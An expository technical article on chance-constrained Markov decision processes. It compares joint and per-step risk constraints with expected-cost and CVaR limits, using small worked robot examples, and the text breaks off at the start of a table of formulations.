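# Chance-constrained Markov decision processes: formulations, Bellman equations, and joint versus individual constraints

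## Markov decision processes, safe sets and constrained policies

A chance-constrained Markov decision process models an agent that acts step by step in an uncertain world and tries to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the probability of failure below a stated limit. The agent might be a rover that has to reach a rock without getting stuck, or a reservoir operator who wants to sell water without running dry. Operations researchers, control engineers and reinforcement learning researchers (who study programs that learn to act by trial and error) all use the model, often with different letters for the same quantities.

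Failure can rarely be forbidden, since in many tasks every available action carries some risk. A chance constraint instead limits the probability of failure. A designer could also subtract a large penalty from the reward for each failure and maximise the result, but Ono, Pavone and colleagues (2014), in *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration*, object that the size of such a penalty is arbitrary and that the people responsible for a space mission usually want an explicit limit on the probability of failure.

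### Origins

Charnes and Cooper introduced chance constraints in *Chance-Constrained Programming* (1959), which dealt with planning over time under uncertainty and included an industrial example. Their method first finds the best probability distributions, then looks for decision rules, of a form fixed in advance, that come as close to those distributions as possible. In *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints* (1963), they stated that the planner may violate a constraint, but only up to a specified probability. They also showed that under certain conditions the problem reduces to an ordinary deterministic one.

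Water engineers brought the idea to dynamic programming, the technique of solving a multi-step problem backwards from its end. Askew (1974), in *Chance‐constrained dynamic programing and the optimization of water resource systems*, limited the probability that a water system fails by imposing a penalty for failure and searching iteratively for the right penalty size. The penalty is only a tool for meeting the limit, so the objection that it is arbitrary does not apply. Askew tried the procedure on four systems. Ono and colleagues consider the water studies of the 1970s specific to their field and lacking in theoretical justification. They also mention work by Rossman in 1977 that limited the expected number of failures rather than the probability of any failure.

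Some of the clearest real risk thresholds come from space missions. Before the rovers Spirit and Opportunity landed on Mars in January 2004, ground operators had to decide whether to correct each spacecraft's course once more. According to Ono and colleagues, the operators checked whether the probability of a safe landing exceeded 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity, which corresponds to risk bounds of 9% and 4%.

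*Mars Exploration Rovers Landing Dispersion Analysis*, by the mission engineers Knocke, Wawrzyniak and colleagues, describes a slightly looser rule, in which the probability of landing "in-spec", or within the limits of the flight system, was one of several factors in the decision. The engineers multiplied the probability of landing on each type of terrain by the probability of an in-spec landing there, and added up the products. For Spirit, nearly all the probability lay on cratered plains, where simulations gave a 97.6% chance of an in-spec landing. At most 1% lay on rough etched terrain, where the chance was 89.4%, and a very small share lay on fresh craters, which the team counted as certain failure even though a lander would have survived in many of them. The totals just before entry were 97% for Spirit and 99% for Opportunity. The terrain figures were uncertain by about two percentage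 points either way, so a chance constraint with a limit given to three decimals can be more precise than the probability estimates used to check it.

That landing involved a single decision. Ono and colleagues had in mind future landers that correct their course in three successive stages, with a new random error after each, which requires a model of sequential decisions.

### The model

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. At each step the agent observes the current state s and chooses an action a. It receives a reward r(s, a), and the process moves to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, lets the reward depend on s′ as well, but averaging over s′ reduces it to r(s, a).

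The Markov assumption is that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action. The state must therefore include everything about the past that affects the future. A delivery robot's state, for example, must include its position, and also its battery charge if a low battery can strand it.

An episode is one run of the task from its initial state to its end, and the horizon is the length of the episode. Some tasks have no natural end, so the sum of their rewards may be infinite. The usual remedy is to multiply a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Control engineers usually minimise costs instead of maximising rewards, which is the same problem with the sign reversed.

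The example that will run through the following sections is about as small as an MDP can be. A robot makes three moves. Before each one it chooses between two speeds:

- A fast move earns 3 and crashes the robot with probability 0.1.
- A slow move earns 1 and never crashes it.

The robot earns the reward for a move even if it crashes on that move. A crash is permanent, and a crashed robot earns nothing more. The process has two states (running and crashed), a horizon of three, and no discounting.

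### Policies

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In its most general form, it takes the whole history of states and actions and returns a probability for each possible next action. Most useful policies are simpler. A Markov policy depends only on the current state and the time, and a stationary policy depends only on the current state. Any of these policies can be random or deterministic, where deterministic means that the same inputs always give the same action.

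Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, add mixed policies, which are important for chance constraints. A mixed policy randomly picks one of several deterministic policies at the start and follows it to the end of the episode, whereas an ordinary random policy may randomize at every step. The two kinds can achieve the same results, provided that both may use the history. For example, suppose the robot tosses a fair coin before setting out to choose between slow-slow-fast and slow-fast-fast. Every outcome would have the same probability if the robot instead made its first move slowly, then tossed the coin to set the speed of the second, and made the third move fast if it was still running.

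Randomized policies can be difficult to justify in practice. Grand-Clément gives the example of medical treatment, where it is hard to explain to practitioners that a random number generator made part of the decision.

For the robot, a deterministic policy amounts to a schedule of three speeds, because only one history is possible under a given schedule while the robot is running, and its choices after a crash make no difference. There are 2³ = 8 such schedules.

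### The Bellman equation

Leave safety aside for a moment and suppose the agent only wants reward. Write Vₙ(s) for the largest expected reward it can still earn from state s with n moves left. Then V₀(s) = 0, and for n ≥ 1

Vₙ(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) Vₙ₋₁(s′) ].

This is the Bellman equation for a finite horizon. It holds because the best continuation depends only on the present state and the number of moves left.

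The robot's crashed state always has value 0, so we only need to calculate the value of the running state. With one move left, fast earns 3 and slow earns 1, so V₁ = 3. With two left, fast gives 3 + 0.9 × 3 = 5.7 and slow gives 1 + 3 = 4, so V₂ = 5.7. With three left, fast gives 3 + 0.9 × 5.7 = 8.13 and slow gives 1 + 5.7 = 6.7. The best unconstrained schedule is to move fast at every step, with an expected reward of 8.13.

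Trying all eight schedules would have given the same result, but enumeration is infeasible in larger problems. With ten states, two actions and ten moves, there are already 2¹⁰⁰ deterministic Markov policies, while the recursion evaluates only 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 combinations of state, action and time.

For a discounted task without end, the number of moves left drops out and one function v appears on both sides:

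v(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ].

Grand-Clément proves that this equation has exactly one solution by treating its right-hand side as an operation that turns one guess at v into another. Applying the operation to two different guesses reduces the largest gap between them to at most γ times its original size. The operation is therefore a contraction, so it has exactly one fixed point, and applying it repeatedly converges to that point from any starting guess.

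The same proof shows that, in the discounted problem, a policy gains nothing by using the past. Suppose a policy, which may depend on the whole history, acts for one step from state s and then receives the discounted value v of the next state. Its expected total is at most v(s), because v(s) is the maximum over actions. Repeating the argument gives the same bound for any number of steps. As the number of steps grows, discounting shrinks the final v term to zero, so the policy's own expected reward is at most v(s). Some stationary deterministic policy is therefore optimal among all policies, from every starting state. For a finite horizon, the same holds for a deterministic Markov policy, whose actions may depend on the time as well as the state.

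### Safe sets and constraints

The safe set contains the states the agent should stay in, and leaving it is a violation. For the robot, the safe set is the single state "running". A violation need not be permanent. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a crashed aircraft with a building that reaches 26 °C on a summer day when it should be at 23 °C. The building can cool down and re-enter its safe set, so you cannot tell from its temperature at the end of the day whether there was a violation at noon. For the robot, the final state is enough to determine whether a violation occurred.

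A chance constraint requires the probability of violation to be at most a risk bound δ. This probability can refer to one step or to the whole episode. In this section it refers to the whole episode, and the next section explains the difference. Ono and colleagues write the risk bound as Δ. Both papers by Schmid and colleagues instead use α for the required probability of safety, so their α = 0.99 corresponds to δ = 0.01 here.

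A constrained MDP (CMDP) is the older and more common way of adding limits to an MDP. Besides the reward, each step has a cost c(s, a), such as fuel used or damage done, and the agent must keep the expected sum of these costs over an episode below a threshold. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) uses the name more broadly, for an MDP with any safety constraint, and counts seven common kinds. Here the name has the narrower meaning. The probability of at least one violation is not, as it stands, an expected sum of one-step costs, which is why, according to Ono and colleagues, standard CMDP methods do not apply to it directly.

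It also undermines the reasoning behind the Bellman equation. Let δ = 0.1 and suppose the robot is still running with one move left. It may go fast if the schedule made the first two moves slow, because none of the permitted risk has been used, but not if the schedule made one of them fast, because that move has already used it all. The state and the time are the same in both cases. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) makes the general point that, because a constraint on the whole episode involves the entire path, the best policy may have to depend on the past, and may even have to be random.

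### What the robot can achieve

Take the schedule slow, fast, fast. The first move earns 1 and the robot certainly survives it. The second earns 3, crash or no crash. The robot is still running for the third move with probability 0.9, and then earns another 3. The expected reward is

1 + 3 + 0.9 × 3 = 6.7.

The robot avoids a crash only if it survives both fast moves. This has probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the failure probability is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19.

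Applying the same arithmetic to all eight schedules shows that four are efficient, meaning no other schedule does better on one of the two numbers without doing worse on the other.

| Schedule | Failure probability | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Slow, slow, slow | 0 | 3 |
| Slow, slow, fast | 0.1 | 5 |
| Slow, fast, fast | 0.19 | 6.7 |
| Fast, fast, fast | 0.271 | 8.13 |

The other four take their risks too early. For instance, fast-slow-slow has the same failure probability as slow-slow-fast but earns less in expectation (3 + 0.9 × 2 = 4.8), because a crash on the first move forfeits the two later rewards.

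With a risk bound of 0.2, the best schedule is slow, fast, fast. With a bound of 0.15, it is slow, slow, fast, and a third of the permitted risk goes unused because no schedule has a failure probability between 0.1 and 0.19. *Dynamic Programming and Probabilistic Constraints*, a technical note from the same period as Askew's work, found that such gaps can arise when these problems are solved by penalizing failure, and that mixed policies fill them. Choosing between slow-slow-fast and slow-fast-fast with a fair coin gives a failure probability of (0.1 + 0.19)/2 = 0.145 and an expected reward of (5 + 6.7)/2 = 5.85. This meets the bound of 0.15 and earns 0.85 more than the best single schedule within that bound, but in half of all episodes the robot follows a schedule with a failure probability of 0.19.

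## What the probability refers to: one step or the whole episode

The failure probabilities calculated for the robot all refer to a whole episode, so 0.19 for slow-fast-fast means that about 19 episodes in 100 include a crash. Much of the control literature limits the risk at each time step instead. A 10% limit at each step can permit a policy that almost never completes a long episode without a violation.

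### The two constraints

Write S for the safe set, sₜ for the state after t moves, and T for the horizon. A joint chance constraint is a single condition on the episode:

P(sₜ ∈ S for all t = 1, …, T) ≥ 1 − δ.

Individual chance constraints are T separate conditions, one for each step:

P(sₜ ∈ S) ≥ 1 − δₜ for each t = 1, …, T.

The bounds δₜ may differ between steps, though most papers use the same bound for every step. *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming* (Wang and Gros, 2022) calls a constraint on the whole episode mission-wide and constraints on individual steps stage-wise.

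The robot in the previous section is a special case because its crashes are permanent. A second robot, which can recover, makes the comparison clearer. It has the same moves and rewards, but it slips off its path where the first robot would crash. Being off the path is a violation, but the robot's next move still earns the usual reward and brings it back to the path, unless that move is fast and it slips again. We call the first robot the crashing robot and the second the slipping robot.

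Suppose the limit for the slipping robot is 10% at each step. The robot is then allowed to go fast on every move, for a reward of 9. The probability that it stays on its path for all three moves is 0.9³ = 0.729, so 27.1% of episodes include a slip. A joint constraint, which would limit the probability of a slip over the whole episode to 10%, rules out this policy.

### From step risk to episode risk

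Let pₜ be the probability that the state is unsafe after move t. The joint failure probability, which is the probability of at least one violation, always satisfies

max pₜ ≤ P(at least one violation) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + p_T.

The left-hand inequality holds because, for every t, an episode that is unsafe after move t contains a violation. The right-hand one is Boole's inequality. Adding up the step probabilities counts a failed episode once for each unsafe step in it, so at least once. The sum is the expected number of unsafe steps, and Wachi and colleagues write the inequality in that form.

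A joint constraint with bound δ therefore implies an individual constraint with the same δ at every step. Conversely, individual constraints guarantee the joint one if their bounds δₜ add up to no more than δ.

The joint risk equals the largest step probability if every failed episode is unsafe at the riskiest step. It equals the sum of the step probabilities if no episode has more than one unsafe step. If violations at different steps are independent, the probabilities of safety multiply, and the joint risk is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_T), where p_t is the probability of a violation at step t. This value lies between the largest step probability and the sum.

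| Case | Risk after moves 1, 2, 3 | Largest | At least one violation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashing robot, fast-slow-slow | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Slipping robot, always fast | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.271 | 0.3 |
| One oil patch | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Crashing robot, always fast | 0.1, 0.19, 0.271 | 0.271 | 0.271 | 0.561 |

In the oil patch case, 30% of episodes have a single patch of oil on the floor. The patch is equally likely to lie under the first, second or third move, and the robot slips there and nowhere else. The first three cases have identical step risks, so they satisfy the same individual constraints, but their joint risks range from 10% to 30%.

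In the last row, failures are permanent. A robot that crashed on its first move is still crashed after the third, so the risk at each step never decreases, and the risk at the last step is the joint risk. For this robot, individual constraints with the same δ at every step are therefore equivalent to a joint constraint with that δ.

The gap between per-step and joint risk grows with the length of the episode. With an independent risk of 10% at each step, the joint risk is 27.1% over three steps, 65.1% over ten, and 1 − 0.9⁵⁰ = 99.5% over fifty. To keep the joint risk over fifty steps at 10%, the risk at each step can be at most 1 − 0.9^(1/50), or about 0.21%. If the dependence between violations is unknown, Boole's inequality guarantees a joint risk of at most 10% when the risk at each step is at most 10%/50 = 0.2%.

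Wang and Gros (2021), in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, derive the general rule that guaranteeing a safety probability of S over N steps in this way requires each step to be safe with probability at least (N − 1)/N + S/N, which is 0.998 in the example. They object that over long missions this nearly forbids violations altogether, and that it makes the controller very conservative.

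Most of that loss occurs when violations cluster in the same few episodes. If they all coincide, each of the fifty steps could have a 10% chance of violation, fifty times the 0.2% that the rule allows. If violations are independent, the limit per step could rise only to 0.21%, about 5% higher, so length alone causes little of the loss. Wang and Gros attribute the loss to the neglected correlation between steps, and note that the Bonferroni inequalities, which refine Boole's inequality, can take some of that correlation into account.

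### Seen from the start or from the present state

The individual constraint above is a promise made at the start of the episode. Another version, common in model predictive control (MPC), applies to the state the agent is in now. An MPC controller measures the current state, plans a few steps ahead, carries out only the first action of its plan, then measures and plans again. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* defines an individual constraint in this way, as a limit on the risk at the next step given the current measurement:

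P(sₜ₊₁ ∈ S | sₜ) ≥ 1 − δ.

With a limit of 10%, the two versions allow the crashing robot different numbers of fast moves. If the probability is computed from the start of the episode, the robot may make only one fast move, because a second would raise the probability of being crashed at the end to 19%. The best schedule is then slow-slow-fast, with a reward of 5. If the probability is computed from the current state, a robot that is still running may always go fast, because the next move carries a risk of exactly 10%. It earns 8.13 on average and crashes in 27.1% of episodes.

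This second figure does not require the steps to be independent. The probability of staying safe throughout is the probability of staying safe at the first step, times the probability of staying safe at the second given that the first was safe, and so on. If the risk at the next step is at most p from every safe state, each of these factors is at least 1 − p, so the joint risk over T steps is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᵀ.

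A limit imposed at the present state may be impossible to meet. A crashed robot, for example, cannot satisfy any limit on the probability of being crashed at the next step. This can also happen when the system can recover from failure. Suppose a heatwave has brought a building to just under its maximum temperature, and even full cooling leaves a 30% chance of exceeding it within the hour. With a limit of 10%, the controller's planning problem has no solution. The same limit applied from that morning may still have been met, because this afternoon could be one of the unlucky cases that the 10% allowed for.

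Control engineers want recursive feasibility, which means that each new planning problem has a solution whenever the previous one did. *Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control using Indirect Feedback* (Hewing, Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) secures this property by imposing the constraint from the start of the episode. Its controller tracks both the measured state and a nominal state, which it carries forward from its own earlier predictions. The measured state affects the objective that the controller minimises, but the safety constraints apply only to the nominal state, with a margin for random error, so a bad measurement cannot make the problem unsolvable.

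Fiacchini, Mammarella and Dabbene (2025), in *Recursive feasibility for stochastic MPC and the rationale behind fixing flat tires*, reject this solution. They argue that a low probability of a puncture does not help a driver who already has one, and that a controller should not plan as if the tyre were sound. They also find it inconsistent to treat a state as unacceptable at the start but acceptable later, only because the controller then replaces the real state with a fictitious one. Their controller always plans from the measured state. When it cannot meet the constraints from there, it enlarges the permitted region by as little as possible, and they prove that the expected need for this fades over time.

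Their argument is convincing as advice on what to do after bad luck, but a guarantee made at the start is still useful. Someone who flies a thousand drones and can accept losing a hundred needs a limit on the average risk over all flights, which that guarantee provides. When a sudden gust hits a single drone, its operator needs to know the risk from the current state. Fiacchini and colleagues' controller accounts for the gust, but while it is relaxing the constraint, its guarantee applies to a larger region than the one the designer specified as safe.

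The same tension affects joint constraints, because a policy that meets one at the start may later reach a state from which the remaining risk is far above δ. Suppose that halfway through an episode, with no violation so far, nine robots in ten are in a state with a remaining risk of 2% and the tenth is in a state with a remaining risk of 50%. The overall risk is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.068, which is within a bound of 10%. Wang and Gros (2021) prove that the initial guarantee continues to hold only as an average of this kind. The remaining probabilities of safety, each weighted by the probability of reaching that state without a violation, add up to the original probability of safety.

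### Why a joint constraint ties the steps together

Let 1(sₜ) equal 1 if the state is safe after move t and 0 otherwise. An individual constraint limits the average of one such number. A joint constraint, as Schmid and colleagues write it, limits the average of their product:

E[1(s₁) × 1(s₂) × … × 1(s_T)] ≥ 1 − δ.

A single zero makes the whole product zero, so whether staying safe on the third move is worthwhile depends on what happened on the first two. The individual constraint for the third move does not involve the other moves, although earlier actions still affect where the agent is by then.

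When individual constraints limit probabilities evaluated from the start of the episode, an agent can do as well with a Markov policy as with one that uses the history. For any history-dependent policy, there is a Markov policy that chooses each action with the same overall probability in each state at each time. The two policies then give every state-action pair the same probability at each step. The expected reward and the individual constraints depend only on those probabilities, so both policies earn the same expected reward and satisfy the same constraints.

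The joint risk can change, as the slipping robot example shows. Under a joint constraint of 10%, the robot can make its first move fast. If it slips, the episode has already failed, so it may as well make the other two moves fast. If it does not slip, it makes them slowly. The joint risk is exactly 10%, and the expected reward is 3 + 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 2 = 5.4.

Before the third move, the robot is on the path in 99% of episodes, and in one in eleven of those it slipped on the first move and has since recovered. The Markov copy of the policy has no memory of earlier slips, so on the third move it goes fast with probability 1/11 whenever the robot is on the path. It still earns 5.4 on average, and the three step risks are still 0.1, 0.01 and 0.01. But some of its fast third moves now fall in episodes that had been free of slips, which raises the joint risk to 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/11) × 0.1, or about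 10.8%. The copy therefore violates the joint constraint even though its individual risks are unchanged.

### When each constraint makes sense

Schmid and colleagues argued in 2023 that for tasks of finite length, a guarantee on the whole trajectory is generally more meaningful than one on each step. Wang and Gros agree. In their example of a vehicle among obstacles, the important risk is that of a collision at some point during the drive, which limits on each step control only indirectly. Roboticists also often state their requirements for the whole trajectory. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) describe a limit on the probability of hitting an obstacle during an episode as a natural way to specify safety, and extend a learning method to handle such limits. They tested the method on a small drone flying between waypoints and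 on a humanoid robot.

Individual constraints are favored partly because they are easier to compute with. They are also popular for tasks without an end. A fixed risk at every step, however small, makes a violation certain in the long run, and Schmid and colleagues note that under mild assumptions the probability of staying safe forever is zero. A joint constraint can then be met only if the risk shrinks quickly enough over time.

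The choice between per-step and joint risk also depends on the kind of harm. A building manager who checks the temperature fifty times and accepts a 10% risk each time should expect five checks above the limit, which is a useful description of comfort. The joint risk, 99.5% if the checks are independent, is of almost no use to the manager, because it counts a building that is too warm once the same as one that is too warm all day. For a crash, the joint risk is the relevant measure, since the first violation causes all the harm.

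### Reaching a target, and several requirements at once

A robot can often satisfy a safety constraint by standing still. To rule this out, designers may require it to reach a target as well. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming*, distinguish three such tasks:

- Invariance means staying in the safe set for the whole episode, as in the joint constraint above.
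- Reachability means entering a target set at some point before the end.
- Reach-avoid means entering the target set at some point, and being in the safe set at every step before that.

In a reach-avoid task, events after arrival do not matter, and a robot that never arrives has failed even if it met no hazard. Reachability is the case with no hazards. All three still give a joint constraint, because success depends on the whole path.

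Suppose the crashing robot must travel at least four metres, and that a slow move takes it one metre and a fast move two. Slow-slow-slow never crashes, so it satisfies any invariance constraint, but it covers only three metres, so its probability of failure in the reach-avoid task is 1. A schedule with exactly one fast move covers four metres and succeeds with probability 0.9, while schedules that begin with two fast moves succeed with probability 0.81. No schedule has a reach-avoid risk below 10%, so a reach-avoid constraint with δ = 0.05 is infeasible, even though slow-slow-slow satisfies the invariance constraint at the same δ.

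Several requirements may also apply at once. For example, a delivery drone should keep clear of buildings and not run out of battery. With m requirements and N steps, there are mN possible violations, and Wang and Gros (2022) define the mission-wide constraint as a limit on the probability that at least one of them occurs. The inequalities above also hold for these mN events. With three requirements and fifty steps, dividing a 10% limit equally using Boole's inequality allows each event a probability of 10%/150, or about 0.067%.

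*Event Constrained Programming* (2025) describes a joint constraint as requirements combined by a logical AND. Such a constraint does not limit how the drone divides its risk, so the drone could have a 10% chance of a collision and no chance of a flat battery. If a collision is much worse than a flat battery, separate limits are better. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) sets a separate limit δᵢ for each safety cost. However, separate limits do not directly limit the combined risk. If two requirements each have a 5% limit, the probability of breaking at least one can be as high as 10%.

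The meaning of "joint" varies between papers. *Chance-Constrained Controller State and Reference Governor* (2020) uses it for several limits at the same time step, while some papers on MPC use it for all the steps within one planning horizon, which is usually shorter than the mission. Wang and Gros avoid the word because of this ambiguity.

Some of the operations research literature also uses "joint" for several constraints that must hold simultaneously under random costs or other random data. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) cites Miller and Wagner (1965) for this usage. A joint constraint in this sense need not concern the safety of an episode.

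## How a chance constraint differs from a limit on expected cumulative cost

Joint and individual chance constraints both limit probabilities. Most work on safe reinforcement learning instead limits the total safety cost of an episode, averaged over all episodes. A survey by Wachi and colleagues lists more than twenty algorithms for constraints on this average and four for joint chance constraints. The average is far easier to compute with, and a strict enough limit on it also limits the probability of failure.

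### The two constraints side by side

An expected cumulative safety constraint is the kind of limit that defines a CMDP. With safety costs c(s, a) ≥ 0 and a threshold d, it is

E[Σₜ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d,

where the sum runs over the moves of the episode. The joint chance constraint from the previous section is

P(sₜ ∈ S for all t = 1, …, T) ≥ 1 − δ.

The threshold d has the units of the cost, such as litres of fuel or euros of damage, while δ is a probability. To compare the two constraints, let c(s, a) be the probability that taking action a in state s leads to an unsafe state. The expected total cost is then the expected number of violations. For the slipping robot, c is 0.1 for a fast move and 0 for a slow move.

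A guarantee that holds "with high probability" is not always a chance constraint. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with high probability, every policy its algorithm runs during training keeps its expected cost below d. That probability is over the randomness in the learning process. The paper notes that the cost of a single episode can still exceed d.

### Why the average is easy

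The occupancy measure of a policy records how often the agent visits each state-action pair. Over a finite horizon it consists of the numbers xₜ(s, a), where xₜ(s, a) is the probability that the agent is in state s after t moves and then takes action a. These numbers cannot be negative, they must agree with the initial state, and they must satisfy

Σₐ xₜ₊₁(s′, a) = Σₛ,ₐ P(s′ | s, a) xₜ(s, a).

The left side is the probability of being in s′ after t + 1 moves, and the right side adds up the probabilities of each way of getting there. Conversely, any numbers that meet these conditions come from some policy. In state s at time t, that policy takes action a with probability xₜ(s, a) divided by the sum of xₜ(s, a′) over all actions a′.

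The expected reward is the sum of xₜ(s, a) r(s, a) over all times, states and actions, and the expected cost is the same sum with c in place of r. The objective and constraints are therefore linear in x, so standard software can solve a CMDP with finitely many states and actions and known transition probabilities as a linear program. With ten states, two actions and ten moves, the program has only 200 unknowns.

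For the slipping robot, the linear program reduces to one unknown, the expected number F of fast moves. Three slow moves earn 3 and each fast move adds 2, so the expected reward is 3 + 2F. The expected number of slips is 0.1F. If the limit is 0.1 expected slips per episode, F is at most 1, and the maximum expected reward is 5.

A designer can also move the limit into the reward. For any penalty λ,

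E[Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ)] − λ E[Σₜ c(sₜ, aₜ)] = E[Σₜ (r(sₜ, aₜ) − λ c(sₜ, aₜ))].

The right side is the objective of an ordinary MDP with reward r − λc, which we can solve with the usual Bellman equation. With a penalty of λ per slip, a fast move is worth 3 − 0.1λ and a slow move is worth 1, so fast moves are better if λ is below 20 and slow moves are better if λ is above 20. At λ = 20 they are equally good, and the limit on slips determines how many fast moves the robot makes.

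Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019) prove in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* that, with the best choice of penalties, this approach gives the same optimal value as the constrained problem. The result holds for discounted problems if rewards are bounded and some policy stays strictly within the limits. They add that the relation between a penalty and the limit it enforces is not simple, and that specifying the limit is often much easier.

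### Why the probability of failure is not a sum

Now suppose the slipping robot is penalized by λ once for a failed episode, however many times it slips. Its objective is the expected reward minus λ(1 − E[1(s₁) × 1(s₂) × 1(s₃)]), and the product does not split into one term per step. Before the third move, a fast move is worth 3 − 0.1λ if the robot is on its path and has not slipped. If it slipped on the first move and has since recovered, the episode has already failed, so the same move is worth 3. The state and time are the same in both cases, so no reward of the form r(s, a) can express the difference. Schmid and colleagues reach the same conclusion for the general problem, where moving the constraint into the objective makes the cost at the end of the episode depend on the whole history.

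In general, no function of the occupancy measure, linear or nonlinear, can give the failure probability either, because two policies can have the same occupancy measure but different joint risks. In the previous section, this was true of the slipping robot's policy with memory and its Markov copy.

The failure probability is still linear in the probabilities of complete paths, because it is the sum of the probabilities of all paths that contain a violation. But ten states, two actions and ten moves already give 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion, sequences of state-action pairs. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* notes that the chance constraint breaks the occupancy-measure structure of CMDPs and generally makes the set of permitted policies nonconvex, so a search can stop at a solution that is only locally optimal.

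### Equal averages, different failures

One policy might cause exactly one violation in every episode, while another causes ten violations in one episode out of ten and none in the rest. Both average one violation per episode, so they satisfy the same limits on the expected number, but their failure probabilities are 100% and 10%. The table also includes a third policy, which causes a single violation in one episode out of ten.

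| Policy | Average violations | Failure probability | Average violations in the worst 10% of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One violation in every episode | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| Ten violations in one episode out of ten | 1 | 10% | 10 |
| One violation in one episode out of ten | 0.1 | 10% | 1 |

Two objections to the expected-cost constraint correspond to different rows of this table. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, object that it can permit violations in every episode, as in the first row, which they consider unacceptable for a self-driving car. *SteinGate* (2026) objects that a policy can offset rare catastrophes with many safe episodes, which is closer to the second row. A chance constraint with δ = 0.1 rules out the first policy but permits the second, so it addresses only the first objection.

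The second and third rows are also equivalent under a chance constraint, because nothing after the first violation counts. This is why the slipping robot moves fast for the rest of an episode once it has slipped. The size of a violation doesn't matter either, so a building half a degree above its limit counts the same as one ten degrees above it.

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) accounts for severity. At the 10% level, it is the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes, shown in the last column of the table. A CVaR limit of 1 permits the first and third policies but not the second, while the chance constraint permits the second and third but not the first.

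The choice of cost determines what kind of severity CVaR measures. The total cost over an episode increases with the duration of a failure. *CVaR-based Safety Analysis in the Infinite Time Horizon Setting* (2021) instead uses the largest cost at any single step, which for a building could be the highest temperature above the limit. A recursion on the original state is again not enough, so the paper adds a variable that records the maximum so far. *SteinGate* takes a more general approach and limits the expected value of a smooth function h of the total cost. With h(C) = C², this expected value is 1 for the first policy and 0.1 × 100 = 10 for the second.

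### From one constraint to the other

Let N be the number of violations in an episode. Then

E[N] = P(N ≥ 1) × E[N | N ≥ 1].

The expected number of violations is the failure probability times the average number of violations in a failed episode. For the first two policies in the table, the products are 1 × 1 and 0.1 × 10. A failed episode contains at least one violation and at most T, so

E[N]/T ≤ P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N].

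The right-hand inequality is Boole's inequality from the previous section. If the expected number of violations is at most δ, the joint chance constraint with bound δ therefore holds, and some algorithms enforce it by limiting the sum of step risks.

The expected number of violations equals the failure probability if the designer counts only the first violation in each episode. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* does this with an indicator that is 1 at the first violation and 0 otherwise. Each episode has at most one first violation, so the probabilities of a first violation at each step sum to the failure probability. The chance constraint then becomes a limit on an expected sum, but computing the indicator requires remembering whether a violation has already occurred.

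The crashing robot needs no extra memory, because its state already shows whether it has crashed. If each fast move it makes while running has a cost of 0.1, the expected costs on the schedule slow-fast-fast are 0, 0.1 and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, which add up to the correct failure probability of 0.19. Counting every step at which the robot is in the crashed state would give 0.1 + 0.19 = 0.29.

For a general cost, Markov's inequality (which is unrelated to the Markov assumption) gives a similar guarantee. If the total cost C is never negative, then for any threshold b > 0

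P(C ≥ b) ≤ E[C]/b.

This holds because episodes with C ≥ b contribute at least b × P(C ≥ b) to the expected cost. Setting C = N and b = 1 gives the earlier bound on the failure probability. Similarly, keeping the expected cost at or below 0.5 is enough to ensure that the probability of a total cost of 5 or more is at most 10%. This limit can be much stricter than necessary. A policy that always costs exactly 2 never reaches 5, but its expected cost is four times the permitted 0.5.

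Replacing the joint constraint with a limit on the expected number of violations can also reduce the reward. Under a joint constraint of 10%, the slipping robot's best policy is the one with a memory, which earns 5.4. Its expected number of slips is 0.1 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.12, which exceeds a limit of 0.1 expected slips. Under that limit, the robot can earn at most 5.

Chen and colleagues prove a general bound on this loss. A policy with a failure probability of δ has at most Tδ expected violations, so its reward cannot exceed the best reward under that looser limit. The multiplier λ at the strict limit δ is the extra reward per unit of extra expected violations, so loosening the limit from δ to Tδ gains at most λ(T − 1)δ. For the robot, λ = 20 and the bound is 20 × 2 × 0.1 = 4, ten times the actual loss of 0.4. The bound is loose here because it allows for failed episodes in which the robot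 slips on all three moves, which are rare even under always-fast. They also note that the loss is zero when δ = 0, because both constraints then rule out any violation.

### A map of seven formulations

Wachi and colleagues compare seven kinds of safety constraint and number them as follows.

| Problem | What the constraint limits |
|---|---|
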